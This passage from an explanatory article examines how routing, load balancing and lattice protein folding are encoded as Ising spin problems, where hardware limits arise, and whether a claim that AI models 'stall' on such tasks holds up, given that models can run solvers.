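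$$E = A\sum_i\Big(1-\sum_p x_{ip}\Big)^2 + A\sum_p\Big(1-\sum_i x_{ip}\Big)^2 + \sum_{i\ne j}\sum_p d_{ij}\,x_{ip}\,x_{j,p+1},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two stops and the position after the last one is the first. The first sum penalizes routes that skip or repeat a stop, the second penalizes positions with no stop or several, and the third is the length of the route. The penalty $A$ has to be larger than the longest distance, or the machine could lower the energy by leaving out a remote stop.

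A route with 20 stops needs 400 spins. The number of possible spin settings has 121 digits, but only about 2.4 quintillion settings are valid routes, so much of the search goes into satisfying the rules. Swapping two stops takes four flips, and the settings in between break at least two rules, which adds a penalty of $2A$ or more. The distances missing from those settings offset only part of the penalty. A specialized routing program avoids these penalties because it moves directly from one valid route to another.

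Every term in this energy involves only one or two spins, so the machine loses its main advantage over NeuroSA. Graph coloring also helps less, because all 20 spins for one stop are linked to one another. The machine therefore needs at least 20 colors and can update at most 20 spins per step on average.

The number of spins grows as the square of the number of stops. A problem with 28 stops needs 784 spins, about the size of the study's largest tests. In 2006, researchers used a program called Concorde to find the shortest route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacturing. Encoding that problem the same way would take 7.4 billion spins.

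Real deliveries have more rules. If a truck can carry at most 1,000 kilograms, the usual method adds ten spins to represent its unused capacity, from 0 to 1,000. The dispatcher also has to decide how much a late delivery matters compared with extra fuel, which the machine can't do.

#### Exact weights

Suppose a dispatcher wants to split a set of loads between two trucks as evenly as possible. If load $i$ weighs $n_i$ and its spin gives the truck, the energy is the square of the difference between the two totals:

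$$E = \Big(\sum_i n_i s_i\Big)^2.$$

Multiplying this out gives a coupling proportional to $n_i n_j$ for every pair of loads. For loads of 400 and 500 kilograms, that product is 200,000, which takes 18 bits to store. Rounding the weights can change which split has the lowest energy.

This task is called number partitioning, and Vadde and colleagues have demonstrated it on their acoustic machine, which did better than simulated bifurcation. The machine's couplings have 15 bits, enough to store the products exactly for loads of up to about 180 units. The 45-spin chip in *An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-Based Ising Chips* has weights from −7 to +7. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* lists bit resolution among the main limits of analog Ising machines. Iftakher and colleagues suggest using more precise memristors, or several per weight, in larger versions of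 their machine.

A digital machine like the Washington University FPGA can store larger weights, but it needs wider adders to sum them. The study's benchmarks barely tested this because their weights are small. Coloring would not help with number partitioning either, because that problem links every spin to every other.

### Turning a protein into spins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The simplest models represent the amino acids as beads on a grid, and the energy drops whenever two beads that attract each other are neighbors. No two beads may occupy the same point.

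One way to encode the chain is to record the direction of each step. On a flat grid there are four directions, so each step takes two spins. This keeps the number of spins small, but the rule against collisions produces high-order terms. Whether the chain returns to its starting point after four steps depends on all eight direction spins, and 36 of the 256 combinations bring it back. For two beads 20 steps apart, the rule involves 40 spins and could expand into about a trillion products. Even a machine that handles terms of any order would need a neuron for each term.

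Another encoding has a spin for each bead at each grid point. It needs only single-spin and pairwise terms but many more spins. The table compares it with similar encodings of other problems:

| Problem | One spin for each | Spins |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Cell and digit | 729 |
| Route with 28 stops | Stop and position | 784 |
| Route with 100 stops | Stop and position | 10,000 |
| 50 beads in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid | Bead and grid point | 50,000 |
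| 100 wires on a 100 × 100 chip grid | Wire and grid segment | 1,980,000 |

Vadde and colleagues' 2,048-spin machine has solved Sudoku. The chip example is tiny by industry standards, yet it would need about twice as many variables as Camsari's machine has. Better encodings can reduce the number of variables, but they often make the terms more complicated.

The search doesn't resemble real folding under either encoding, although IISc's caption suggests it does. When spins encode the direction of each step, changing one early step moves every later bead at once. With a spin for each grid point, a single flip leaves a bead in two places or in none.

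The bigger difficulty is calculating the energy accurately. A real protein has thousands of atoms, bends at continuous angles and interacts with the water around it. Small errors in the calculation can make the wrong shape appear to have the lowest energy, and even a perfect optimizer would then return that shape.

Protein structure is also an odd choice of example for something AI cannot explore. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which learned from known structures, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. It doesn't simulate how the chain folds, but the final shape is enough for many purposes in biology. AlphaFold would be a learning and inference machine in WashU's classification.

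### When the objective is hard to write down

Designing a chemical compound raises the same problem with the objective. A chemist wants a compound that works, stays stable and can be made, and no short formula covers all of that. Shaffer's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* describes other WashU scientists who are training AI to model how to synthesize new compounds. Winn's *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (2026) reports on CrysVCD, a component that MIT researchers added to AI models that design materials. CrysVCD helps ensure that proposed materials are stable and practical, which could save researchers the time and money they spend screening out unusable ones.

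Drivers also respond to changes in traffic-light timing. A plan that is best for today's traffic may draw more cars onto the faster roads, so the planner has to predict the new traffic before deciding which plan is best.

In cryptography, a clear objective can still give the search little guidance. A good cipher scrambles its output completely if one bit of the key is wrong, so a nearly correct key looks no better than a random guess. Annealing works best when partial improvements lead toward the solution.

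### Other kinds of discovery

An Ising machine finds the best setting after someone has written down every variable, rule and weight, while scientific discovery often includes deciding what to look for.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that runs a complex materials simulation from start to finish. The simulation gives researchers new information, which they can use to decide what to study next. An Ising machine could help with one step of such work, such as finding the best arrangement of atoms under an energy formula that the scientists already trust.

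Mathematical proof is closer to WashU's idea of discovery, because a computer can check exactly whether a proof is correct. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) of Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, lists mathematics, biology and materials science among the fields where AI is producing breakthroughs. But nobody knows in advance how long a proof will be or which intermediate results it will need, so an Ising version would have to fix a maximum length and provide spins for every possible step. Its energy would also be misleading, because a proof with only one invalid step would have low energy but may be worthless.

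Some systems fall between the two kinds of discovery. Scientific American describes MELVIN, a program that the physicist Mario Krenn built to combine the parts of standard quantum experiments. In 2016 it found a way to create complex entangled states of several photons, and Krenn at first thought the result was a bug. MELVIN had searched among combinations of known parts, much as an optimizer does. Its answer was also a scientific discovery, because physicists learned from it that they could do something they had thought impossible.

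### Do AI models "stall" on these problems?

IISc says today's AI models "stall" when faced with a logistics network, a microchip to route or a cryptographic lock. It gives no test results to support this, and the preprint contains no comparison between the machine and any AI model.

The statement is most plausible for a language model that cannot run code, because it would have to do the search in writing. At ten attempted flips per second, a search of 10 million steps would take it almost 12 days, while the Washington University FPGA needs a tenth of a second. The model might find a shortcut by reasoning about the problem, but it would have trouble matching a dedicated search program on a large random problem.

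However, the statement is misleading because current models can write and run code. A model could pass one of the study's 250-variable satisfiability problems to an ordinary SAT solver. For a delivery route, it could write the distances and rules in the format a routing program needs. Argonne's agents already operate specialized simulation software in a similar way.

AI can also improve the search programs themselves. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to write programs and keeps the ones that score best. One of its programs helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers, a combinatorial problem much like those in logistics. According to Google, the program recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

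The model can still make mistakes when it translates a request into a formal problem. If it leaves out a bridge's weight limit, the solver may return a shortest route that crosses a bridge the truck cannot use. A discovery machine would make the same mistake if given the same incomplete problem.
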